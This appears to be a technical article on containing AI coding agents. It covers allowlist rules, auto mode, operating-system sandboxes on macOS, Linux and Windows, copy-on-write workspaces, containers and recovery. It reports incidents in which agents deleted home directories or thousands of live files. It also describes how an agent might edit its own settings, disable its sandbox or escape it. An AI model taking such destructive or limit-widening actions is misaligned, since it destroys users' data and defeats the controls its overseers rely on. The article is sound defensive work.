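Developers often create allowlist rules in the middle of other work. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing `npm test` with any options. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Codex can propose a rule when it asks for permission, and OpenAI advises users to review the proposal carefully. In VS Code, a user can permanently approve a command prefix, which also approves any arguments that follow it.

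These options show the user roughly what they are allowing, and the resulting rules can be quite narrow. Rules that developers write by hand can be much broader. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent in practice to allowing any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

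Anthropic doesn't make clear what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they are percentages of all active users, then about 97% of the people who wrote a rule wrote one that lets almost anything run. If they are percentages of the people who wrote a rule, that figure is 48%, or about 24% of all active users. Either way, many developers who appear to approve commands individually have given the agent a way to run almost any code without asking.

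The figures come from an announcement promoting a replacement for manual approval, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise how badly the old system worked. But OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports, without giving a number, that a "sizable minority" of users in internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had saved a rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox turned off.

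Trębacz and colleagues attribute overly broad allowlist rules to frequent approval prompts. By default, Codex has to ask before going beyond its sandbox, often for ordinary network requests or simple Python scripts. A developer who has approved ten harmless scripts may reasonably decide that the next one will be harmless too, and write a rule allowing Python to save time. That rule also covers every Python script the agent writes later, and Codex runs all of them outside the sandbox.

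A company could try to keep these rules narrow by writing them centrally, but someone would have to maintain them as tools and projects change. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, instead made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic says Garner's development process no longer depends on command allowlists maintained by hand.

### Why auto mode ignores the broadest rules

In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness checks the user's command rules before it calls the automated reviewer, and a command that matches an allow rule normally runs without review. A rule allowing all Python commands would therefore let every Python script run unreviewed. Anthropic writes that such rules would keep "the commands most capable of causing damage" from reaching the reviewer.

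Auto mode ignores allow rules that could let the agent run arbitrary code, including rules for all shell commands, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for package-manager commands that run scripts. Python commands then go to the reviewer, which tries to predict what the script will do from the code the agent wrote earlier in the session. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply, as do the user's deny rules.

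Anthropic says any list of dangerous rules "will inevitably be incomplete", and has already had to extend its own. Until version 2.1.236 of Claude Code, auto mode kept allow rules for Monitor, a tool that also runs shell commands, so a rule allowing the whole tool let those commands run without review. A rule allowing the project's own test command is less obviously dangerous because it looks narrow, but it stays in force even though the agent may be able to change the tests.

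Auto mode suspends broad allow rules but leaves them in the user's settings, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer might switch from auto to manual mode to supervise a delicate task more closely, but if they once allowed all Python commands, the agent's Python scripts will now run without a prompt or a review. Anyone planning to rely on manual approval should delete such rules first.

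### What a program allowlist still stops

Program allowlists remain useful when an agent brings in new software. An agent that is missing a tool it needs might download a prebuilt program from a website. A command rule that allows Python would let a script download and start that program. Santa in Lockdown mode would block the program if no rule covered it, however the agent tried to start it, because Santa checks the file when the operating system is about to run it. The same check helps when an attacker uses prompt injection to try to make the agent install malware.

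Santa does not check the libraries that an approved program loads while running, including the compiled code in many Python packages. An agent blocked from running a tool might also build it from source, and Santa would automatically approve the result if the company trusts the compiler.

A company can also use an allowlist to control which coding agents its developers run. A Team ID or signing ID rule can allow an approved agent, and a CEL rule can refuse versions signed before a certain date, which would help keep developers on versions with recent safety checks. These rules work only for agents that ship as standalone programs. Aider, for example, is a Python package, so the allowlist would check the Python interpreter, not Aider itself.

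Ordinary allowlists can't distinguish an agent from the developer, because both run the same programs from the same account. Santa 2026.9 can if the company also uses Workshop, North Pole Security's management platform. A rule can attach a label to Claude Code and every program it starts, and other rules can check for that label. For example, a company could let developers use a cloud administration tool freely but require a fingerprint whenever an agent starts it. That would be practical for tools an agent rarely needs, but requiring a fingerprint every time an agent ran Python would give developers a new reason to turn the protection off.

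## Sandboxes that give the agent fewer rights than the developer

Program allowlists and command rules have to recognise a harmful command before it starts, whereas a sandbox limits which files a command can change. If the sandbox allows changes only in the workspace, `rm -rf ~/` can't delete anything outside it, and neither can a Python script that tries to delete the same files.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of using agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown as companies give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. A sandbox limits the damage even from failures that nobody predicted.

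### Least privilege, privilege separation and permission

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. A privilege is a right to do something, such as change a particular file. The principle was mainly meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to an error-prone agent at least as well as to an attacker.

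Sandboxes for coding agents follow the principle of least privilege only roughly. An agent fixing one spelling mistake needs to write to one file, but a typical sandbox lets it write to the whole project. Access is this broad because nobody knows at the start of a session which files the agent will need, and too tight a limit would stop the work.

Privilege separation means dividing work between processes or accounts so that each holds only the rights it needs. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. The OpenSSH server used to keep administrator rights throughout every connection, so a bug almost anywhere in its code could give a stranger control of the machine.

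The design splits the server into a privileged process, called the monitor, and an unprivileged child process that handles the network traffic. The child must send the monitor a request for any operation it lacks the rights to perform. For example, the server proves its identity by signing a message with a secret key. When the child requests this signature, the monitor checks that the request is valid at that stage of the login and returns the signature without revealing the key. If the child makes an invalid request, the monitor shuts down.

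About two thirds of the code then ran without special privileges. If bugs are spread evenly, two thirds of new ones would give an attacker no extra rights, though Provos and colleagues call this a rough estimate. OpenSSH's past security flaws are better evidence. The design would have limited the damage from several of them, including some that nobody knew about when the team built it.

A harness can divide its work in a similar way, keeping the developer's rights for itself and running the agent's commands with fewer. But OpenSSH gives the child process all of the user's rights after login, because its design protects the rest of the machine from the user's session. A coding agent with those rights could still delete the user's home directory, so its sandbox has to take some of them away.

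Unlike a sandbox, an approval prompt leaves a command's rights unchanged. It is a modern example of what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "prescript", a rule that brings in human judgement before access. A developer who approves `rm -rf tests/ ~/` without noticing the `~/` loses the home directory. If the same command runs inside a sandbox, the operating system protects the home directory even though the developer approved the command.

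Codex blurs this distinction, because approving a command there can also let it run outside the sandbox.

### How macOS and Linux enforce the limits

A program can open or delete a file only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Python and `rm` delete files with much the same system calls, so a limit in the kernel applies to both.

On macOS, coding agents use a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile of allowed and forbidden operations and starts the command through `sandbox-exec`, which applies the profile. The harness can easily change the limits by generating a different profile for the next command.

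Linux has several mechanisms, which developers often combine:

- Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the computer. Codex uses it to make the whole disk read-only, then makes the permitted folders writable again. It can also hide other processes and remove the network connection.
- Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict itself. The program gives the kernel a list of folders it may read or write, and the kernel enforces the list from then on. This needs no administrator rights.
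- Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can block a whole kind of request, but it suits folder limits poorly because its basic filter cannot read the path that a program passes to the kernel.

Codex now uses bubblewrap and keeps Landlock as a fallback for older setups. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

Child processes inherit the sandbox's limits. If a sandboxed shell starts Python and Python starts `rm`, all three have the same restrictions, and none can remove its own. This closes the gap that `cleanup.py` exposed in allowlists and command rules, because the limits apply even if the harness never inspects the script. Barbaste and colleagues found that in Codex, a sub-agent (a second agent that the first starts to do part of the task) also inherits its parent's sandbox.

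A sandboxed command may be able to get around its inherited restrictions by sending a request to a program already running outside the sandbox. Docker, which runs software in containers, is a common example because the `docker` command sends its requests to a background service that usually has much wider rights. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command reach this service would "effectively grant access to the host system".

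The sandbox also has to start. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy has blocked bubblewrap unless an administrator adds an exception. If Claude Code cannot start its sandbox, it normally shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn on `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which makes a failure to start the sandbox an error. Otherwise a missing package on one laptop could leave a developer without a sandbox for months.

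### The Windows features that OpenAI rejected

Windows has no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suits a coding agent, so Wiesen's team at OpenAI looked at its existing isolation features. AppContainer suited programs with much narrower and more predictable needs than a coding agent's.

Windows Sandbox is a small virtual machine that opens a fresh Windows desktop and discards everything on it when the session ends. It can run almost any software and isolates it well from the real machine. But Codex has to work on the developer's own copy of the project with the developer's own tools, and the fresh desktop has neither, so OpenAI would have had to set up the tools there and move files in and out. Windows Home also lacks the feature, so some users could not have used Codex this way.

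Integrity levels looked more promising. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high integrity, and a process cannot write to anything with a higher label than its own, even if the user's account has permission to. The team could have run commands at low integrity and relabelled the workspace as low without administrator rights.

The label would have let any low-integrity process on the machine write to the project, including programs unrelated to Codex. Windows assigns the low level to its least trusted programs, so a measure meant to protect the developer's files from the agent would have exposed the source code to tampering by other software.

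### Two checks on every write

The team built its own file limits from three ordinary parts of Windows. A security identifier (SID) is an identity that Windows attaches permissions to. Every user and group has one, and a program can create a SID that belongs to no user or group. An access control list (ACL) on a file or folder lists which SIDs may read, change or delete it. A process token holds the identity and privileges of a running program.

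During set-up, Codex creates a SID called `sandbox-write`. It adds this SID to the ACL of the workspace, with permission to write, execute and delete, and does the same for any other folders the user has made writable in the settings. It then starts each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice:

- **User check:** the account that runs the command must have permission to write there.
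- **Sandbox check:** at least one SID on the token's restricted list must have permission too.

The restricted list contains three SIDs: `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group for all users. A write therefore succeeds only if both the user and at least one of these SIDs have write access. The token can only take rights away, because the user's own limits still apply to every command. The table applies this rule to some typical locations.

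| Location | User check | Sandbox check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code in the workspace | Passes | Passes through `sandbox-write` | Write succeeds |
| The developer's Documents folder | Passes | Fails | Write fails |
| `.git` in the workspace | Passes | Fails, because set-up denies `sandbox-write` | Write fails |
| A system file only administrators may change | Fails | Fails | Write fails |
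| A folder outside the workspace that Everyone may change | Passes | Passes through Everyone | Write succeeds |

The last row is a weakness because the sandbox cannot fully protect folders that the Everyone group can write to. *Windows*, OpenAI's guide to running Codex on that system, tells users to look out for a warning about these folders. Removing the group's write permission fixes the problem, but someone first has to check that no other program relies on it.

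The token applies the extra check only to writes. Reads depend on the account's normal permissions, so in the original design a command could read anything the developer could.

The current design keeps the write-restricted token and its restricted list but runs commands under separate Windows accounts so that firewall rules can apply to them. Those accounts cannot normally read the developer's profile folder, so set-up gives them read access to it and to the folders that hold Windows and installed programs. In February 2026, OpenAI's developers stopped giving the accounts access to `.ssh` and a few other folders after finding that OpenSSH reports a problem if other accounts can read its private keys.

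All these permissions are changes to the developer's real disk. They can be slow to apply, depending on how the workspace is organised, and slow to change later. Wiesen considers them fairly unobtrusive because the write permissions belong to a SID that only the sandbox uses. But the technology site Gadget Hacks reports that one user traced faults in the Vivaldi browser and in Cricut Design Space, a craft program, to Codex's ACL changes. Reinstalling the programs did not help, and the faults disappeared only after the user removed the ACL entries by hand. This is one person's diagnosis, but a security team should test the sandbox with its own software before installing it on every laptop.

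Company policy can also block the current design, which needs an administrator to approve the set-up. Some managed laptops forbid new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of login that the sandbox accounts use. Codex can then fall back to the original design, which keeps the file limits but has weaker network limits. Rules meant to harden the laptop can therefore weaken the agent's sandbox, unless the IT department makes an exception.

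### The `$HOME` deletion inside a sandbox

In the GPT-5.6 cases, the model tried to point the variable `$HOME` at a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory by mistake. The same mistake would have done much less damage with the two checks in place.

Suppose a developer called Ana starts Codex in `C:\Users\ana\shop`, which becomes the workspace. The agent sets `$HOME` to a temporary folder for a test. Later it runs a command to delete `$HOME` and everything in it, but the variable again contains `C:\Users\ana`. The command works through Ana's files one at a time:

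1. It reaches `C:\Users\ana\Documents\thesis.docx`. Ana owns the file, so the user check passes. No SID on the restricted list may delete it, so the sandbox check fails and the file survives.
2. It reaches `C:\Users\ana\shop\cart.py`. Ana may delete this file and `sandbox-write` may too, so Windows deletes it.
3. It reaches `C:\Users\ana\shop\.git`. Ana may delete the folder but `sandbox-write` may not, so the project's history survives.

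Ana loses any uncommitted work in `shop` but keeps the rest of her home directory. She can restore `cart.py` from Git if she committed it. The sandbox protects the rest of her files even if nobody notices what `$HOME` contained.

OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that these deletions happened most often with the sandbox off (quoted in Willison, 2026), which fits this result. But the automated reviewer was off too, and Sottiaux gave no figures that would separate their effects.

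Matt Shumer, an AI investor, reported a similar incident. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that a Codex agent deleted most of the files in Shumer's Mac home directory during a clean-up. A reviewing sub-agent reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Seatbelt should have blocked nearly all of that deletion if Codex had been running with its usual limits. The sandbox was therefore probably off, which also leaves any sub-agent that inherits its parent's sandbox settings unrestricted.

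A sandbox would have only partly limited the damage from the December 2025 command that Willison quoted. The command named three project folders as well as the home directory. If the agent was working in the project, a sandbox would have let it delete those folders and any other writable files in the workspace.

The result also depends on where the developer starts the agent. If Ana had started Codex in `C:\Users\ana`, her whole home directory would have been the workspace, and `thesis.docx` would have passed both checks.

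### Why `.git` and the agent's settings stay read-only

Codex keeps the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only even inside a writable workspace. They need this protection because changes to them can have effects outside the sandbox or after the session ends.

Keeping the `.git` folder read-only prevents a careless deletion from destroying the project's committed history. The folder also holds hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as before a commit. If a sandboxed agent could write a hook, Git would run it with all the developer's rights the next time the developer committed from an ordinary terminal.

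The `.codex` folder can hold settings for the agent itself. An agent that could edit them might make more folders writable in its next session. The `.agents` folder can hold instructions that later agents will load. An agent might change any of these files without bad intentions. For example, it might trace a failed build to a setting that limits it, then change the setting as it would fix any other bug.

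Protecting `.git` also makes ordinary work less convenient. Committing writes to that folder, so the agent cannot commit from inside the sandbox. The developer has to commit the changes or let the agent run `git commit` outside the sandbox.

Files elsewhere on the machine can cause the same problem. Anthropic warns against letting the agent write to shell start-up files such as `.bashrc`, or to the folders where the shell looks for programs, because something outside the sandbox will run their contents later. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, argues for limiting files and network connections together partly for this reason. A hijacked agent with free network access could send out SSH keys. If it could change any file, it could escape the sandbox and then get network access.

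Even with these three folders protected, the agent can normally edit the project's build scripts and tests. If the developer later runs `npm test` in a terminal outside the sandbox, the agent's changes run with the developer's full rights. The developer can avoid this by running the tests in the sandbox, or by reading the changes to these files before running anything.

### Which coding agents have a sandbox

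Barbaste and colleagues compared the mechanisms in eleven systems. They used the versions available in July 2026, except for Claude Code, whose code dated from March.

| System | How it can isolate commands |
|---|---|
| Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted tokens on Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Bubblewrap or containers on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted tokens on Windows |
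| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, if the user turns it on |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Containers or bubblewrap, if the user chooses one |
| Hermes | Containers, remote machines or cloud services, with no isolation for local commands |
| Pi | Nothing built in, but extensions can add a sandbox or a virtual machine |
| OpenCode | None, relies on command rules |
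| Mistral Vibe | None, relies on command rules and prompts |
| Aider | None |
| OpenClaw | None |

Gemini CLI also removes environment variables that look like passwords or tokens before it runs a command. Restricting file access would not hide these variables, because a program receives them directly when it starts.

The July comparison does not support the idea that only big projects have the resources to build a sandbox. An earlier edition of the study had suggested this because the two largest systems were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems. In the July comparison, Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and no operating-system sandbox. Its developers worked on other features, such as a short list of catastrophic commands that stay blocked even in full-access mode, including deleting the top level of the disk. This list has the same weakness against scripts as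 Claude Code's critical-path check.

Pi has no sandbox by design. According to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is a reasonable concern, since a developer who thinks the sandbox covers everything may stop paying attention to what it leaves exposed. The argument is strongest for attackers, who will look for gaps. It is weaker for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, because even a partial limit on writes would have saved most of the files in the deletions described earlier.

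The market has changed since the study. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in October that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor all had a built-in sandbox. These sandboxes may still be off, so a security team should check the setting on each machine as well as which product is installed.

Some developers want stronger separation than these sandboxes provide, so they run the agent's commands in a container or a virtual machine. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototypes that run every command in a separate Linux system.

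### Sandlock and the cost in speed

An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so a sandbox that is noticeably slow to start would delay all its work. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox designed to avoid this delay. It needs no administrator rights and no container image (the packaged copy of an operating system's files that a container starts from).

Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that are known before a command starts, such as which folders it may write to. The kernel applies these rules on its own. Other rules depend on what the command does while it runs, such as which web server it contacts. For those, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can apply a rule reliably, Sandlock blocks the operation.

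Sandlock's supervisor copies the address a program tries to contact, checks the copy and opens the connection itself. If it only approved the address and let the kernel make the connection, the kernel would read the address again from the program's memory, where another part of the program could have changed it after the check. The arrangement resembles OpenSSH's, in which an unprivileged process requests actions from a more privileged one.

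Sandlock can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing packages needs network access, but the tests that follow may not, so a harness could cut it off when the tests begin. Wang and Zheng warn against using program names as the security barrier, because code can rename a tool or do the same job another way. The supervisor can use a name only to decide when to change the limits that the kernel enforces.

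A harness can give different rights to different parts of one command, which is privilege separation within a single task. In one example, a first process may read a private data file and pass its text to a second, which converts it to uppercase and cannot open the private folder. A fault in the second process could corrupt the text it received but could not expose the other files. The separation works only if someone has divided the task sensibly. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the user accepts or discards them.

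Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on an ordinary Linux computer with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Several of the tests used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed with no sandbox |
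| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed with no sandbox |
| Redis delay that 99% of requests stay under | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long as with no sandbox |
| Typical small network exchange, with the supervisor checking each message | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

An extra 5 ms per command is too little to notice. Over a session of 40 commands it adds up to a fifth of a second, whereas starting a new Docker container for each command would add about ten seconds. A harness could avoid most of that delay by keeping one container open. The network check nearly triples the time of a very small exchange, but a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second, so the added delay is too small to notice there too.

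The Redis results are less informative about coding because those tests used Sandlock's default rules, which the kernel enforces almost alone. Holding back file changes sends many file operations through the supervisor in the default set-up, and a large build performs many such operations. The paper gives no timing for such a build. Python, Node, pytest and the build tool `make` all ran unmodified once Sandlock gave them access to their temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng left a wider test of development tools for later.

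Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether the limits worked, such as trying to read a forbidden file or exceed a memory limit, and Sandlock passed them all. The checks confirm that the basic rules work, but they were not attempts to break out. Sandlock's protection depends on the Linux kernel having no exploitable flaws, and Wang and Zheng recommend a virtual machine for running hostile code from many different customers. Sandlock won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12, whereas Claude Code by default continues without a sandbox if it can't start one.

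### What the agent can still damage or disclose

Everything writable in the workspace remains at risk, including uncommitted code and files that Git ignores. The risk can even rise slightly, because one of Claude Code's sandbox modes runs sandboxed commands without a prompt. That is much of the sandbox's appeal, but nobody may see a command that deletes work. Developers also tend to widen the writable area, because tools such as `kubectl` and `npm` sometimes need to write elsewhere. A short list of writable folders in a company's settings does not by itself prevent this, because Claude Code combines that list with the developer's own.

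The agent could still disclose any file it is allowed to read, and the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes both let commands read most of the disk by default. Sandlock instead blocks access to the home directory except where the user allows it. Claude Code users can get a similar result by denying reads throughout the home directory and then allowing them in the project. They may then have to add exceptions, because many development tools keep their settings in the home directory and fail if they cannot read them.

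Some of the agent's tools run outside the sandbox. Claude Code sandboxes shell commands and the processes they start, but its file-editing tools follow the harness's permission rules instead. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the developer's real desktop. MCP servers and hooks (commands that the user has set Claude Code to run at certain points) also run outside the sandbox. An MCP server that can write files could therefore delete a folder that the agent's sandboxed shell could not. Developers can sandbox MCP servers separately. Anthropic has released its sandbox as a standalone program that can run one, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of running one with the `codex sandbox` command.

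Commands can also run outside the sandbox with permission. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests adding it to a list of commands that run outside. If another command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it with an option called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, which normally requires the user's approval. This lets work continue when a limit is too strict, but it also gives an overeager agent an approved way around the limit. The developer has to decide from a prompt whether the command should have been blocked. A company can disable the option with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting, but commands on the excluded list still run outside.

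Sandboxes have also had security flaws, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*.

File limits on the laptop don't protect the remote systems that a cloud token gives access to. A sandboxed command may be able to delete a production database if it is allowed to read the token and connect to the provider. Protecting the database requires limiting where the agent can connect, or using a token that doesn't have permission to delete it.

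## Working on a copy and recovering lost data

A sandbox doesn't protect the workspace itself, but that matters much less if the workspace is a copy. The developer can review the agent's changes, then keep or discard them.

Working on a copy protects well against accidental damage because nobody has to recognise the bad command in advance. It works only if the agent's commands can't reach the original, and the options below differ mainly in how well they ensure that.

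| Where the agent works | What it shares with the laptop | Main cost | Which errors it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Git working tree | User account, all other files, `.git` folder | Disk space, missing dependencies | Bad edits to the project's files |
| Copy-on-write workspace | Kernel, unchanged file data | A suitable file system or extra software | File changes made through the workspace |
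| Container | Kernel, mounted folders | An image with the project's tools | Damage to files outside the mounts |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, mounted folders | A second operating system, more memory | The same, plus damage to the system itself |
| Remote machine | Only the code and credentials sent to it | A separate environment to maintain | All direct damage to the laptop |

### A second working tree

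Git can check out a project into a second folder, called a worktree. OpenAI's *Worktrees* describes how the Codex app uses one for each task, so that an agent can rewrite a file while the developer edits another version of it. If the developer starts from a branch with uncommitted changes, Codex copies those changes into the worktree too.

A new worktree may lack installed dependencies and files that Git ignores, such as `.env`. OpenAI's *Local environments* suggests a setup script to restore them. Git also copies every tracked file into the worktree, even those the agent won't change. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents that try several approaches at once, calls this a poor fit for projects with large design files or model weights.

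A worktree doesn't limit what an agent can access, so an agent that runs `rm -rf ~/` in one deletes the real home directory. All worktrees also share one `.git` folder, so a branch deleted in one disappears from the others. Codex's sandbox prevents this by keeping the folder read-only. A worktree is therefore most useful as the workspace of a sandbox.

A copy can also contain links back to the original, as one developer found in September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer told Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the live files alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations. During the clean-up, Claude Code followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, along with about 7,300 it was supposed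 to delete, in under two minutes.

The account goes back to the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online. If it is accurate, the agent was following its instructions as it understood them. A sandbox that allowed writes only in the test copy would have protected live files stored elsewhere, because the operating system checks a file's real location.

### Copy-on-write workspaces

Copy-on-write means that two copies share stored data until a program changes one of them. Apple's file system, APFS, can clone files this way. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a system that gives each agent its own workspace, reports that cloning 100 to 1,000 files on APFS took 0.71 to 6.28 milliseconds. Creating 1,000 files took 15.6 milliseconds on the Linux file system Btrfs and 35.1 milliseconds on ext4, which has to copy the data.

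A clone of the whole project folder includes untracked and ignored files, so the project is more likely to run immediately there than in a worktree. But the clone also includes any passwords in `.env`. Because it is an ordinary folder, the agent can still access files outside it unless a sandbox prevents that.

Other systems let the agent see the original files but store its changes separately. Wang and Zheng's *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes BranchFS, which copies a file into a separate folder the first time the agent modifies it. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS leaves the original in place and records a marker that hides it from the agent. Sandlock can use BranchFS to hold back a command's changes.

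*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole disk. Under its Linux file system, YoloFS, `rm -rf ~/` would empty the home directory only in the agent's view. The user gets a list of changed, deleted and renamed files and decides whether to apply the changes. The agent cannot apply its own changes, but it sees what each command did and can return to an earlier state.

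In a test of 11 tasks where a routine command, such as a code checker, secretly did damage, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected the change.

These projects had only 10 to 41 lines, so a missing file was easy to notice. A developer reviewing thousands of changes could miss a deletion as easily as in an approval prompt, but the real files remain intact until that review. In tests on a 1 GB file, YoloFS read and wrote within about 2% of the ordinary file system's speed.

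### Containers and what developers mount in them

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network. It uses the host's kernel but gets its programs from an image, so someone has to build an image with the right tools.

The agent can see a folder on the laptop only if the developer mounts it, which makes it available inside the container. A mount normally gives access to the real folder, so what the container protects depends largely on which folders the developer mounts.

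Suppose Ana, the developer in the earlier `$HOME` example, mounts only her `shop` project in the container, as `/work`. The container's home directory is `/home/dev`, which holds none of her files. If the agent runs `rm -rf ~/`, Ana deletes the container and starts another. The agent can still delete the contents of `/work`, which is her real project folder.

Now suppose the agent can't find her Git settings, and Ana fixes this by mounting her whole home directory as `/home/dev`. The same command would then delete her documents, photos and keys, the files she most needed to protect, even though the container is running correctly.

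Mounting credentials as read-only doesn't stop an agent from using them. If Ana mounts `~/.aws` this way, the agent can't delete her cloud token, but it can read the token and use it to delete her company's servers. Passing the token in an environment variable is no safer. OpenAI warns that code an agent writes can read a key placed in its environment. Mounting the socket that controls Docker is worse, because the agent could use it to start a second container with any folder on the laptop mounted.

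OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says developers can run Codex in full-access mode, with its own sandbox off, if they intend a container to be the security boundary. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including Codex's own credentials. OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories, and its example container adds a firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations.

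### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a program inside it can't attack the host's kernel directly. This matters much more for hostile code than for a mistaken deletion, which a container with the same mounts would limit just as well. For an error-prone agent, a virtual machine is mainly useful when the agent needs administrator rights or its own copy of Docker, because any damage it does to the operating system then stays inside the virtual machine.

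A virtual machine also makes it easier to save the state of the whole system. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a Git diff preserves only files under version control, whereas a full snapshot also keeps installed packages, databases and running services. If an agent ruins a test database inside the machine, the developer can restore the snapshot instead of rebuilding the database.

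Some virtual machines start quickly. Wang and Zheng list a startup time of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, which runs stripped-down virtual machines, and about 300 milliseconds for Docker without administrator rights. A virtual machine with a full desktop system takes longer to start and needs more memory.

Docker sells Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines. By default, it blocks mounts of common credential folders such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. Docker says that in a sandbox, the command behind the December 2025 deletion would have wiped the workspace but left the real home directory intact.

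Only commits stored somewhere else can be restored after a workspace is wiped, although Docker describes the workspace as reproducible from the source repository. If the workspace is a writable mount of the developer's project, deleting it also deletes uncommitted edits and the local `.git` folder. Docker's option to work in a separate worktree is a sensible choice for any clean-up task.

### Remote machines and Codex cloud

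With a remote machine, the agent has no access to the laptop's disk unless someone sets up a connection. Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted version of Codex, runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the process:

1. OpenAI prepares a container with the project's code from a chosen branch or commit.
2. The developer's set-up script installs dependencies. It has internet access and can use secrets, such as the password for a private package server.
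3. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access.
4. The agent edits files and runs tests.
5. The developer receives the answer and a diff, which shows the changed lines, and can turn it into a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes).

The two phases work because installing software usually needs the network and sometimes a password, while editing and testing often need neither. By the time the agent starts, it has no access to the password or the network, so it cannot leak the password.

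A developer can weaken this protection without noticing. Codex removes only values stored as secrets, while ordinary environment variables remain available for the whole task. A set-up script that writes a password into a settings file could also leave it for the agent to read. Codex caches the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business accounts everyone with access to that environment shares the cache, so colleagues' agents might find the password too.

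The developer can also allow internet access during the agent phase. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends permitting only the necessary sites and methods.

Running the agent remotely has drawbacks. Codex cloud starts from a branch or commit, so it can't access a database running on the laptop or edits that exist only there. OpenAI suggests running the agent locally or on another development machine if a project won't work in its cloud. The developer still has to read the diff before running the new code on a laptop.

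Some cloud agents have more access. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* advises giving the agent the same secrets and network access as a developer, so it can test its work properly. Running the agent in the cloud protects the laptop's files, but the agent can still damage anything those secrets give it access to.

### What Git can and cannot restore

Recovery matters when an agent has reached the original files rather than a copy. Zhong and colleagues examined public reports of file misuse. Among those where they could tell whether the data was recoverable, 31% were easy to fix, often with one Git command, 29% took substantial effort, 17% involved partial permanent loss, and 23% involved total permanent loss. The real share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly restored.

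The table shows which safeguards can bring back different kinds of loss, assuming each safeguard was in place beforehand.

| What the agent destroyed | Local Git commits | Commits pushed to a server | Disk snapshot | Offline backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committed file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncommitted edits | No | No | As of the last snapshot | As of the last backup |
| Untracked or ignored files | No | No | As of the last snapshot | As of the last backup |
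| Files outside the repository | No | No | If the snapshot covers them | If the backup covers them |
| The `.git` folder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everything on the disk, snapshots included | No | Yes | No | Yes |

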